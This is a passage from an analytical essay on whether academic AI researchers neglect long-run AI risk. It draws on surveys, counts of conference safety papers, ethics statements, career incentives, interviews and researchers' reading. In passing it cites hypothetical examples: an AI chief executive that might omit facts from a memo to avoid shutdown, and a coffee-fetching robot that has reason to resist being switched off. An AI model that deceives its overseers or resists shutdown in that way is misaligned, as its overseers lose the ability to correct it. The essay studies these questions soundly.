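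The UCL group's objection to forecasts is a good reason not to treat the numbers as facts about the future, since people who are good at training neural networks may not be good at predicting the 2040s. But the objection matters less when the aim is to find out what researchers believe. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI or specify a date, so this is a loose measure, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that academics regard the whole subject as fantasy. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%).

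### What they think their colleagues believe

Researchers may misjudge each other's views. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing, the branch of AI that produced ChatGPT, and published the results as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Of the 480 respondents, 327 had at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, and 36% of those 327 agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreeing that something is plausible commits a person to much less than giving a probability does, but the survey took place before ChatGPT was released.

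Survey respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. They guessed that 47% would agree that larger versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% agreed.

This error may affect what people publish, because researchers write for reviewers whose opinions they have to guess. The doubters were the majority here and overestimated the size of the other side, so the error isn't evidence that worried researchers are hiding their worry from colleagues who secretly share it.

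In early 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about their opinions and the reasons for them. Most had published papers at two leading conferences. Gates asked whether and when they expected AGI, then presented two arguments. The first was that a very capable system will pursue exactly what its designers specify, which may differ from what they want. The second, a version of the off-switch problem, was about an AI chief executive that must send people a short memo for approval before it acts. It knows that they might shut it down, so it might leave things out of the memo.

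Gates explained each argument before asking for a reaction, so the interviews are better evidence of how researchers respond to the problem when prompted than of how often they consider it on their own. They help address Avin's complaint that surveys show what people think but not why, because Gates published the transcripts. The 97 researchers gave their views in private because someone asked them to, so this comparison counts the interviews as Gates's engagement with the subject rather than theirs.

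### Counting the papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, and labeled 2,328 of the nearly 56,000 papers, or 4.2%, as being about AI safety.

| Conference year | Share about safety | Number about safety |
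|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The growth is too large to be explained by classification errors, but even a low error rate could distort the early figures. If the language model wrongly labeled one paper in 500 as safety research, it would add about five false papers in 2019, more than half of that year's total. In 2026, the same error rate would add about 24, or roughly 2% of that year's total of 999.

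The count also depends on how authors describe their work, because the model's only input is the abstract. Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that most work relevant to humanity's survival is also relevant to smaller problems, so authors tend to justify it by those smaller problems. Such a paper might not look like safety research. Once safety became a popular subject, authors had a reason to use the word in their abstracts, even for work they would have done anyway. Both habits would make the growth look faster than it was.

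The definition of safety research matters even more. The narrowest definition would include only papers that explicitly discuss extinction or permanent loss of control. Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk at length, so the share of conference papers doing so in 2019 was presumably close to zero. The LessWrong count uses a broader definition, and its largest category is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Interpretability might one day reveal a machine's hidden aims, but it also helps banks explain why their software refused a loan.

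A still broader definition of safety research would include robustness, which means that a system keeps working when its inputs change, for example when somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign. Many researchers were already working on robustness in 2019, so a count of nine papers must leave most of that work out. To take an invented example, if the three conferences accepted 100 other robustness papers in 2019 and 600 in 2026, including them would raise safety research's share of papers from 0.3% to 4.0% in 2019 and from 8.3% to 13.3% in 2026. The share would then have grown about threefold, instead of 25-fold.

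In the other direction, if one in twenty of the 999 papers from 2026 explicitly discussed extinction or loss of control, the narrow share would be about 0.4%. The figure for that year could therefore be 0.4% or 13.3%, a more than thirtyfold difference, depending only on the definition used. Critics of the field will prefer the narrow definition, and its defenders will prefer the broad one. The broad definition is right for asking whether anyone is working on methods that might help control advanced AI. The narrow one is closer to measuring whether the field discusses its own long-run future, because a paper on stickers and stop signs contains no view about the long run.

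The measured share also depends on which papers are included in the total. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, tracks a much wider range of research than three conferences cover. Its current figures cover English-language work from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. In an earlier count, for the years up to 2023, ETO found that about 2% of all AI research was about safety. That total includes many papers that apply AI to farming, medicine or finance, whose authors had little reason to mention safety.

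Neither measure fits academic computer science exactly. The conference totals mix university authors with company authors, and companies do a good deal of safety research. The totals also omit work published elsewhere, such as *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

### Belief and output side by side

The share of safety papers has not moved in step with researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023. By the end of 2024, that share had nearly tripled from its 2023 level and the median had doubled to 10%. Something other than a change in typical opinion must have caused much of the early growth in safety papers.

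It is harder to say how many safety papers there should have been, because that depends on what researchers could usefully do about a 5% chance of disaster. But AI Impacts also asked whether society should give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted more and 12% wanted less. In 2019, the main conferences accepted nine safety papers. In 2024, when the share of safety papers had reached about 4%, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more priority for this research.

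By the researchers' own standard, the field was doing too little in 2016 and still too little in 2024. That standard is weak, because it is easy to tell a survey that society should do more of something while expecting someone else to do it.

### Computer scientists in the Swedish newspapers

Conference papers are short and specialised, so researchers might save their thoughts about the long run for a wider audience. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) test this for Swedish newspapers. They searched for opinion articles from 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about AI.

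Three academics, all native Swedish speakers, divided the 74 articles among themselves and classified each by the risk at the centre of its argument. They counted a concrete, present problem as short-term risk, and a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence as long-term risk. They classified 11 articles as long-term, 31 as short-term and 32 as neither. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, more than any other group of writers, including eight of the 11 on long-term risk.

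Computer science was the most common discipline among the academic authors, with 15 entries. Thirteen were classified under short-term risk, two under no risk and none under long-term risk. The long-term articles came mainly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one author wrote all four of those from mathematics.

This is the most direct evidence that computer scientists in particular avoid the subject, but it is weaker than it looks because the table of disciplines apparently counts each co-author separately. It has 53 entries, many more than the number of articles academics wrote. Among the other disciplines, 14 of 38 entries (37%) were for long-term risk. If computer scientists had chosen long-term risk at that rate, the chance of finding none would be about one in a thousand if all 15 had written alone, but about one in ten if they had written only five articles between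 them. The table lists data science separately, and one of its two entries was for long-term risk.

The classification also misses some engagement with the long run. Moa Johansson of Chalmers University of Technology, one of the study's authors, had co-written two of the articles and left the other coders to classify them. The title of one means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Under these rules, an article like that would most naturally go into the short-term group because it emphasises short-term risks. But a reasoned dismissal of long-run fears is also engagement with them, so some of the 13 short-term entries may be from computer scientists who discussed the long run and found the fears exaggerated.

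Sweden is also only one country, and it has few prominent voices on AI. Bruinsma and colleagues suspect that computer scientists in the United States write more about long-term risk.

### What nobody has counted

The conference counts begin in 2019, long after most of the complaints about the field's silence. Nobody has applied the same method to the computing literature of the 1960s or the 1990s, so the evidence for those decades is well-known works and the memories of people who were there. Nobody has measured how courses and textbooks treat the subject either, and nobody can count the papers that reviewers rejected or that researchers decided not to write.

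The surveys also do not link each respondent's beliefs to what that person writes. Doing so would be fairly easy, because AI Impacts and the UCL group both found their respondents through published papers. With the respondents' consent, the two groups could check whether people who put the risk at 25% write about it more often than people who put it at 1%. If they don't, something other than opinion determines what gets written.

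The largest omission is fiction, because only the academic side of the comparison has systematic figures. A fair test would need the same people to judge stories and papers from the same years by the same definition. Reading enough novels used to be impractical, but software could now help. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from podcast interviews, 209 of them about existential risk. Someone could adapt the method to fiction, although conclusions are rarely as plain in a novel as in a podcast interview.

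The result would still depend on the choice of total. If one science fiction novel in ten dealt with machines that surpass people, science fiction would be ahead of the conferences, where 0.3% of papers in 2019 were on safety, by about thirty to one. But science fiction is the part of literature that people set aside for such subjects, while the conferences cover all of machine learning. If science fiction made up 5% of all novels, the share among all novels would be 0.5%, which is less than twice the conferences' 2019 share, and by 2026 the conferences would be far ahead.

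## Which incentives and institutions discourage academics from the subject?

If opinion alone does not decide what researchers publish, their working conditions might. In 2020 Critch and Krueger suggested four reasons why there was so little technical writing about existential risk from AI:

- The problem concerns so many people, living and future, that a single researcher can hardly take it on.
- Computer scientists had no custom of discussing, in their publications, the harm that new technology might do.
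- Most research that could help humanity survive also helps with smaller problems, so authors explain it by the smaller ones, which are more concrete.
- The public first met the idea as a science fiction trope, and sensational media coverage put some academics off.

They said these factors "might have led" to the shortage, but did not test them. The reason about fiction concerns the subject's reputation. The other three concern how academics work, and later studies are somewhat relevant to each of those three.

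### Too big for one person

Reducing extinction risk resembles what economists call a public good. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny, who in 2007 described extinction risks as market failures because a person who invests in reducing them gets no perceptible benefit. If a professor spent five years making extinction slightly less likely, everyone alive would share the benefit, but only the professor would have given up the time.

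But researchers can't charge for most basic research. A mathematician can't sell a theorem, for example, so universities reward the work with jobs and reputation. Researchers can also work on a small piece of a large problem, as four of them did in "The Off-Switch Game". Critch and Krueger themselves described 29 research directions, many of which they expected others to pursue for unrelated reasons. The number of people affected may therefore explain why few researchers attempted a complete plan, but it explains the shortage of ordinary papers only if universities failed to reward work on the small pieces.

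### The missing custom of writing about harm

There is good evidence that researchers seldom wrote about harm. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most-cited papers that NeurIPS and ICML published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Ninety-eight did not mention any possible negative effect of the work, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it. If researchers did not write about how their work might be misused within a year, no special explanation is needed for why they did not write about the next fifty years.

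A group within the Association for Computing Machinery had already complained about this in *It's Time to Do Something*, a 2018 blog post that they later reissued (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They compared computing to a medical profession that wrote only about a treatment's benefits and ignored its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to require every paper and grant proposal to consider all reasonable impacts, good and bad.

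They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. They replied that researchers already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, and should try as hard to forecast harms. This reply applies equally to the long run, since a proposal that promises cures for diseases in twenty years already contains a twenty-year forecast.

Hecht and colleagues thought the field viewed its own work too favourably, but Birhane and colleagues' figures suggest something a little different. Of the 100 leading machine learning papers, 68 did not mention any societal need, and only four carefully connected the work to one. Most left out the work's effects on the world, rather than promoting the benefits and hiding the dangers. Both accounts may be right, because Hecht and colleagues were also describing grant proposals and press releases, where researchers have to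 tell outsiders why the work matters.

Even these reformers did not have superintelligence in mind. They proposed significant media coverage as a first test of which impacts are "reasonable", and by 2018 newspapers had covered Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI for four years. But the reformers' examples were low pay for online piecework, blockchains' energy use, social media, jobs lost to assistive technology and unequal access to digital health.

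Their plan also gave grant applicants a reason to avoid discussing dangers. It advised reviewers to be very critical of any proposal likely to do more harm than good, on the grounds that taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. An applicant who seriously discussed a danger would therefore give the panel a reason to refuse funding. Under the plan, conferences would still publish papers on harmful research, but hiring and tenure committees would count repeated harmful research against its author.

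In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, and let reviewers flag papers for a pool of ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the chairs sent 13 papers to the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data.

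Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the ethics statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". On average, a statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Birhane and colleagues had found no mention of harm in 98 papers out of 100, so this is still a large change, although they looked only at highly cited work and did not count words.

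The statements were less useful for the long run. Ashurst and colleagues found that many of them discussed the familiar topics of privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. NeurIPS had also told authors that they could skip the discussion if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. About a quarter of the papers on theory and on optimisation did so, compared with 2% of those on applications. The rule is sensible when a paper's main risk is misuse by, for example, a bank, but it exempts the wrong papers for the long run, because general methods are the most likely to matter in forty years.

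The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It dealt mainly with misuse, bias and energy consumption, even though OpenAI had said since its founding that it was trying to build AGI. This fits Critch and Krueger's suggestion that people explain their work in terms of smaller, more concrete problems. But the authors may instead have considered those problems more urgent, and we can't tell from a published statement which explanation is right.

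NeurIPS dropped the separate section on broader impacts after one year. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and replaced the section with a checklist on which authors state whether they discussed negative impacts. Authors had few examples to copy, and one year was too short to show what the section would have produced once it became customary.

Later evidence suggests that such rules change what authors write more than what they do. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had flags, and the team traced 446 of these that the authors resubmitted elsewhere or posted publicly after a rejection or withdrawal. The authors changed nothing relevant to the concern in 217 papers and mainly changed how they described it in 153.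 They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for example by removing people's identities from the data.

The true effect could be larger, because Nishi and colleagues could not see projects that authors abandoned after a flag. They count changes of wording as a failure, which is reasonable if the purpose is to protect people from harmful research. But the gap between computer science and fiction is in what people wrote, so a rule that changed only the wording could narrow it if the new words were about the long run. This rule probably did not narrow the gap, because its flags concerned data, consent, discrimination and similar matters.

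### What reviewers can check

Reviewers also influence a subject by deciding what counts as a result. Birhane and colleagues recorded the qualities that researchers claimed for their work. They found an emphasis on performance in 96% of the papers they studied, on generalisation (how well a method copes with new data) in 89%, on quantitative evidence in 85% and on novelty in 77%. They found no mention of autonomy, justice or respect for persons in any of the papers.

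Researchers usually measure performance by a score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. A paper on what AI might do to society by 2060 has no such score. Even a finished experiment can be hard to publish if its score is disappointing. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) calls for publishing more work in which a new method fails to beat an old one, arguing that researchers put too much weight on predictive performance and that this gives them unhealthy incentives.

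Birhane and colleagues' percentages come only from accepted papers, though. They show what researchers thought worth stressing, which is indirect evidence of what reviewers reward. We would need the rejected papers to know whether reviewers turned away work on AI's long-run future or never received any.

Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, explain why a reviewer might prefer a paper with measurable claims. A reviewer can look at the experiment behind a claim that a benchmark rewards the wrong thing. Assessing a claim that the field should change direction is harder, especially for a reviewer with many papers, because it requires judging where research is going over many years and defending that judgement in writing. According to an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, AAAI's 2026 conference had about 23,000 papers under review,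 nearly twice as many as the year before, which comes to about 69,000 reviews at three per paper.

Yang and colleagues studied the review scores of 191 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method. On a ten-point scale, papers proposing a new direction averaged 6.29 and papers proposing a repair to current practice averaged 6.24, so reviewers do not seem to have punished ambition. The result leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review or that authors withdrew, because these were not public. Reviewers of position papers also expect to read opinions, so they may be more tolerant than reviewers for the main conference. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that whatever discourages academics happens before they submit a paper, not during review.

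### A junior researcher's choice

A researcher first decides what to spend a year on. A hypothetical assistant professor has time for five projects before her department considers her for tenure, and the department expects at least three papers at good conferences. If a conference rejects a paper, she can send it to the next one, up to three times in all.

A paper that improves a benchmark score has a 30% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted, so its chance of being published within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A speculative paper on the long-run future of AI has a 10% chance each time, or about 27% over three attempts.

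| Her five projects | Chance of at least three papers |
|---|---|
| Five benchmark papers | 78% |
| Four benchmark papers and one speculative paper | 66% |
| Five speculative papers | 13% |

One speculative paper lowers her chance of tenure by 12 percentage points. If a published speculative paper were worth ten times as much to the world as a benchmark paper, the speculative project would be worth about four times as much on average (0.27 × 10 against 0.66 × 1). But her department counts each paper once, so the project would still be a bad choice for her, even if she weren't timid and nobody forbade the subject.

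The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the speculative paper had a 20% chance at each attempt, she would lose only five points by including one. Evidence about reviewers is therefore important, and Yang and colleagues' scores suggest that the penalty for ambition may be small, at least among position papers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that hiring, grant and tenure committees may regard a paper about a new direction as speculation, which would make writing one riskier for junior researchers. They did not measure this, and researchers may believe in a penalty that does not exist. Nobody seems to have checked whether researchers write more about the long run once they have tenure.

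The known cases are mixed evidence on whether career risk keeps junior academics away from the subject. Of the early writers, Weizenbaum and Hofstadter were established professors and Nilsson had retired, but this is weak evidence because the best-known authors of any period tend to be senior. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student when he led the work on the off-switch model, and so was Krueger when he and Critch wrote their survey. However, Hadfield-Menell's co-authors included his supervisor, Russell, whose textbook most AI students have used, and a student with such backing takes less risk than one without it.

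Even a tenured professor is not completely free to work on the long-run future of AI. Doctoral students do much of the work in a computing group, and they need publications to get jobs. Grants also limit the choice of subject, since American ones commonly last three to five years and the next application has to report results from the last grant. In that time, a project on controlling machines that do not exist yet can produce theorems or experiments on today's systems, but it can't show that the method works on the machines it is meant for.

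Another fear about funding is that talk of danger will hurt everybody's grants. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, calls this the "Keep it Quiet" objection, which holds that public discussion of the risks might bring on regulation or another AI winter. He reports that some senior researchers, whom he does not name, were worried about the effect on funding of a paper on deliberately malevolent AI and contacted the people who wrote it. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who campaigns on the issue and compares some of his opponents to people who deny climate change. This is one anecdote from one side, but it describes a motive that people would rarely put in print themselves.

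### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues give the fullest account of how academics and company researchers talk about the subject. They invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students. The other five came from other companies and non-profits.

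Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data. Seventeen participants expected AI to progress from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own.

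Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough for the rest of that path, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student thought that today's language models could not produce research ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

Every participant from the leading companies described regular discussions of the subject at work, and one said that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. The academics had often given it little thought, and a doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever did. A professor explained that scepticism is part of academic culture, in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", though he himself saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

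The two remarks that best support the idea of a taboo are weaker evidence than they first appear. One participant, a company researcher, said that in universities "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something", which is a vague description of other people's workplace. Another, a doctoral student who was at least describing their own surroundings, said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Neither remark mentions anyone actually losing a grant or being turned down for a job. They are evidence that some people expect a penalty, which may be enough to keep them quiet.

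Some of the more sceptical participants thought that the companies' enthusiasm needed explaining, rather than the universities' reserve. Companies answer to investors, not reviewers, they argued, so they gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. A start-up founder, explaining why he expected companies to release their best models, said that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year.

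This is a good reason to discount companies' public forecasts. It explains less well what colleagues say to each other in private, where no investor is listening, though employees with shares have their own reasons to believe in the technology. A former company researcher offered another explanation, that people inside the companies had watched the systems improve for years and had seen one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Participants also mentioned that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, part of the divide comes from who moved, and would exist even without pressure in either place.

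Yampolskiy suspects the opposite bias. He argues that people whose careers and shares depend on AI have a reason to deny that it is dangerous, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. Both accusations could be true if companies exaggerate what their systems can do and play down what could go wrong. But a warning about an intelligence explosion implies that the technology is both powerful and dangerous, so a company could have a financial reason to give the warning or to avoid it. We can't judge whether the warning is true from the motive alone.

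The sample was small and not random, which limits what anyone can conclude. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, seven had written on self-improving AI or related subjects, eight had taken part in workshops close to it, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. The academics were therefore unusually interested in the subject. Ordinary professors may think about it even less, but academics with an unusual interest may also meet more ridicule than their colleagues would. Because there were only nine academics, a difference of two or three people would change the findings about them. Field sorted the interviews into themes alone, with nobody checking his judgement, and used an AI model to classify some of the opinions. The reported figures are also inconsistent. In the summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their most capable systems for internal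 or government use, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did.

The divide may also be partly between California and everywhere else. A professor from China said people there considered an intelligence explosion far off or impossible, and Chinese AI companies cared about applications and making money. Participants familiar with Germany and Britain described similar doubts. Field and colleagues treat these comparisons as speculative because so few participants could make them.

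### Where the money, computers and people went

The companies' role in research had grown quickly before any of these interviews. In Birhane and colleagues' sample of highly cited papers, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. If we also count papers that companies helped to fund, the later figure is 79%, close to the 81% with university ties.

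Among all the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020, not just the most influential ones, 39% had a company author and only 6% came from companies alone, according to Ashurst and colleagues. Most of the papers with a company author also had university co-authors. So "moving to industry" often meant that a professor took a second job or a student spent the summer at Google, and the university's name stayed on the paper.

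Financial incentives also discouraged academics from the subject. The column in Communications of the ACM describes fifteen years of intensifying competition for flat research funding in the United States, and predicts that federal money for computing will shrink. It contrasts this with reports of AI researchers negotiating pay packages of $250 million. Very few people get such an offer, but students would notice if a department lost even a few of its best-known AI researchers.

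Computing power may matter more than pay. No university department can afford to train a leading model, so academics can study only smaller models or the versions that companies release. Some long-run questions depend on seeing how the newest systems behave before release, and research on those questions moved to the companies that had the systems. If companies start to keep their best models to themselves, as many of Field and colleagues' participants expected, academics will see even less. In 12 of the interviews, participants gave protecting a competitive advantage as a reason companies would do this.

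Cost can't fully explain why academics neglected the subject, though. The off-switch model, Good's argument and Solomonoff's equations needed no computer. Before about 2015 hardly any AI research was too expensive for a university, and academics wrote little about the long run then too. The shift to industry helps explain why companies led once the subject became experimental, but not the earlier neglect by universities.

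Critch and Krueger compared their own research plan with five others on the subject, dating from 2014 to 2018, and only one of the five had a university computer scientist as its lead author. That was a set of research priorities from 2015, led by Russell. Two of the others came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the independent organisation that Chalmers knew as the Singularity Institute, and one came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had authors at Google and OpenAI, along with two from Stanford and Berkeley.

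Critch and Krueger's remark that no technical agenda discussed existential risk at length is true only if read strictly, since one of the five has "Superintelligence" in its title. They noted that much of the other thinking on the subject was informal or non-technical. An independent institute could publish such work because its donors already cared about the subject. It did not have to persuade a general panel of computer scientists, but this also meant that it had less contact with people who might have found its mistakes.

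*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did more to bring academics in. Yang and colleagues say it lists five kinds of safety problem, each with experiments that people could try, and credit it with shaping much of the research that followed. One of the five was how to stop a robot from causing damage that its instructions don't mention, as Williamson's humanoids do. The paper's example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. A student could build a small simulation of that and report a score.

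### New centres, tracks and workshops

Some of the incentives have since changed, but computing departments had done less by 2021 than Yampolskiy's list of safety centres that year, at MIT, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, suggests. His link for MIT leads to the Future of Life Institute, an independent charity. The Oxford institute, which Bostrom directed, belonged to the philosophy faculty, and the university closed it in 2024. The Cambridge centre developed within the humanities. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, is the clearest example of a safety centre within computer science. Critch worked there when he and Krueger wrote their survey.

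A centre of this kind changes a junior researcher's incentives. Her colleagues can judge work on the long run, a senior person will write her a recommendation letter, and the grant was meant for this subject. Outside funders can also pay for such work directly. The ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program, which trains people for safety research, paid for Field and colleagues' interviews, which an ordinary computing grant would probably not have covered. The drawback is that funders who worry about AI will tend to support people who share the worry.

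Funding did not quickly increase the number of safety papers at the main conferences. The Future of Life Institute gave its first research grants in 2015, many to university researchers, but by the LessWrong count those conferences were still accepting very few safety papers in 2019. Either four years was too short or the grants were too small. The number rose steeply after ChatGPT came out, when companies were hiring safety researchers, students were asking to work on the subject, and researchers had capable systems to experiment on. These changes happened together, so we can't tell from the counts how much each contributed.

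NeurIPS and ICML have also opened separate tracks for position papers, and NeurIPS says its track is for work that advances "a new perspective, idea, or research direction". Researchers can therefore submit a speculative paper without presenting it as an experiment. But when Yang and colleagues classified the 191 papers from 2025 that they could obtain, 143 (75%) proposed improving an existing practice, for example with a better benchmark. Another 33 proposed a new direction, 11 described the state of the field, and four predicted where it was heading.

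A language model classified the papers, and a person who labelled them independently agreed with it 81% of the time, so the smaller figures are rough. Yang and colleagues did not sort the papers by subject, so a paper that proposes a new direction could also be about the long run. Still, the tracks invited the kind of work that academics are said to be afraid to submit, and few people sent in forecasts. Academics may have distrusted the invitation, or had no forecast they were ready to defend. Only one of the 191 papers stated what evidence would count against its position.

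In April 2026 ICLR hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on AI with recursive self-improvement, the repeated self-redesign that Good had said would lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues mention the workshop as a sign that the discussion has reached academic venues, though they place it at ICML. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers for the workshop, more than ten times the number of safety papers that all three main conferences together accepted in 2019, although workshops usually have less strict acceptance standards than conferences.

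The organisers say on the workshop's ICLR page that self-improvement is no longer a speculative vision and is becoming "a concrete systems problem". Programs now rewrite their own code and instructions, so researchers can measure whether the changes help. Computer scientists normally take up a subject once they can measure it, which favours the parts they can test. The organisers mainly asked how to build self-improving systems that are powerful and reliable, but they also invited work on how to govern them. The accepted papers include *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* and *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, which concern what such systems can do. It is still much harder to design an experiment on what would happen to people if the systems succeeded.

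## Has the link with science fiction kept researchers away or drawn them in?

Critch and Krueger suspected that science fiction had put some academics off writing about existential risk, but they offered no evidence. They could be right even though many AI researchers love science fiction. A student might choose the field because of Asimov and then, as a professor, avoid writing anything that sounds like him.

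### How scientists draw the line

Philosophers have long looked for a rule that separates science from everything else. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked what scientists gain by drawing such a line, an activity he called boundary-work. He found that it brings them authority and career opportunities, denies these to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protects their research from political interference.

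One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave popular lectures. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and rested on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but stressed theory and knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Both descriptions fit some science, and Tyndall chose between them according to the rival he had in mind.

AI researchers had all three of Gieryn's motives. Their field had lost money and standing in the AI winters, so it helped to sound sober. People outside the universities were attracting public attention with talk of superintelligence, and a frightened public might demand regulation. But having a motive to draw a line between science and non-science doesn't mean the line is in the wrong place. Edinburgh's anatomists were right when they did boundary-work against the phrenologists, who claimed to read character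 from the skull.

The phrase "science fiction" is useful for boundary-work because it is ambiguous. It can mean that an idea first appeared in a story, that nobody can build it yet, or that it is impossible. Only the last is an objection to the idea, and it needs an argument. In his 1947 story, Williamson suggested that a powerful machine will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out. Nobody could have built such a machine in 1947, but that has no bearing on whether he was right.

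### Who gave an argument?

In 2016 the first AI100 panel dismissed superhuman robots in a sentence beginning "Unlike in the movies", and gave little reason beyond their association with science fiction. In the panel's defence, it was writing partly for general readers, many of whom had got their ideas about robots from the movies.

In a 2017 *MIT Technology Review* article, Rodney Brooks listed "Hollywood scenarios" among seven common mistakes in AI predictions and gave a substantive objection to them. Films often add one astonishing machine to the world as it is now. Brooks argued that a real superintelligence would arrive in a world that had already adapted to many less capable machines. He disagrees with Good on this point, because people will have little time to adapt if machines improve as explosively as Good expected.

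In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Facebook, published "Don't Fear the Terminator" on *Scientific American*'s website. They argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that machines lack this drive because they have no such history. This is a good answer to the film but a weaker one to Wiener's example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner without any drive to dominate. Stuart Russell's standard reply is that a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because being switched off would prevent it from fetching the coffee.

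Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, complains that critics often attack film plots instead of hypotheses. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who ran a think tank on the subject and co-edited a 2013 collection of essays about it, points out that nearly all careful writers on the risk reject the idea of a robot uprising and see the danger in machines that are indifferent to people. He adds that some critics even attribute film plots to authors who have disowned them. But his two examples of this are articles in *The Guardian* and *Ars Technica*, so his evidence is stronger against journalists than against academics.

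Eden also draws a line between science and science fiction. He writes in one heading that "pulp" singularities are not scientific hypotheses, and he mocks *The Matrix* for having machines farm people for electricity when a human body, he says, generates no more than a potato. His reason for drawing the line is that a spontaneously hostile machine would need human traits that nobody had put there. His collection followed each essay with a short rebuttal, often by a known critic, which made it hard for anyone to rely on a label instead of an argument.

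These examples show that computer scientists used the comparison with films, sometimes in place of an argument, though nobody has counted how often. The examples do not show that anyone dropped a project because of the comparison. Academics described a fear of ridicule to Field and colleagues in 2025, but they did not name such a case either.

### What twenty researchers read

There is more direct evidence that fiction attracts people. For *What AI researchers read* (2022), Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found six roles for literature, which Dillon's *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022) illustrates:

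- **Research focus:** William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a team working on networks think about a "cooler interface", though it did not give them their research ideas.
- **Career choice:** Asimov's robot stories made one person want to become an expert in cognitive robotics.
- **Community:** a major AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them.
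- **Communication:** researchers used films such as *The Terminator* when talking to the public, sometimes to explain how unlike the real science they were.
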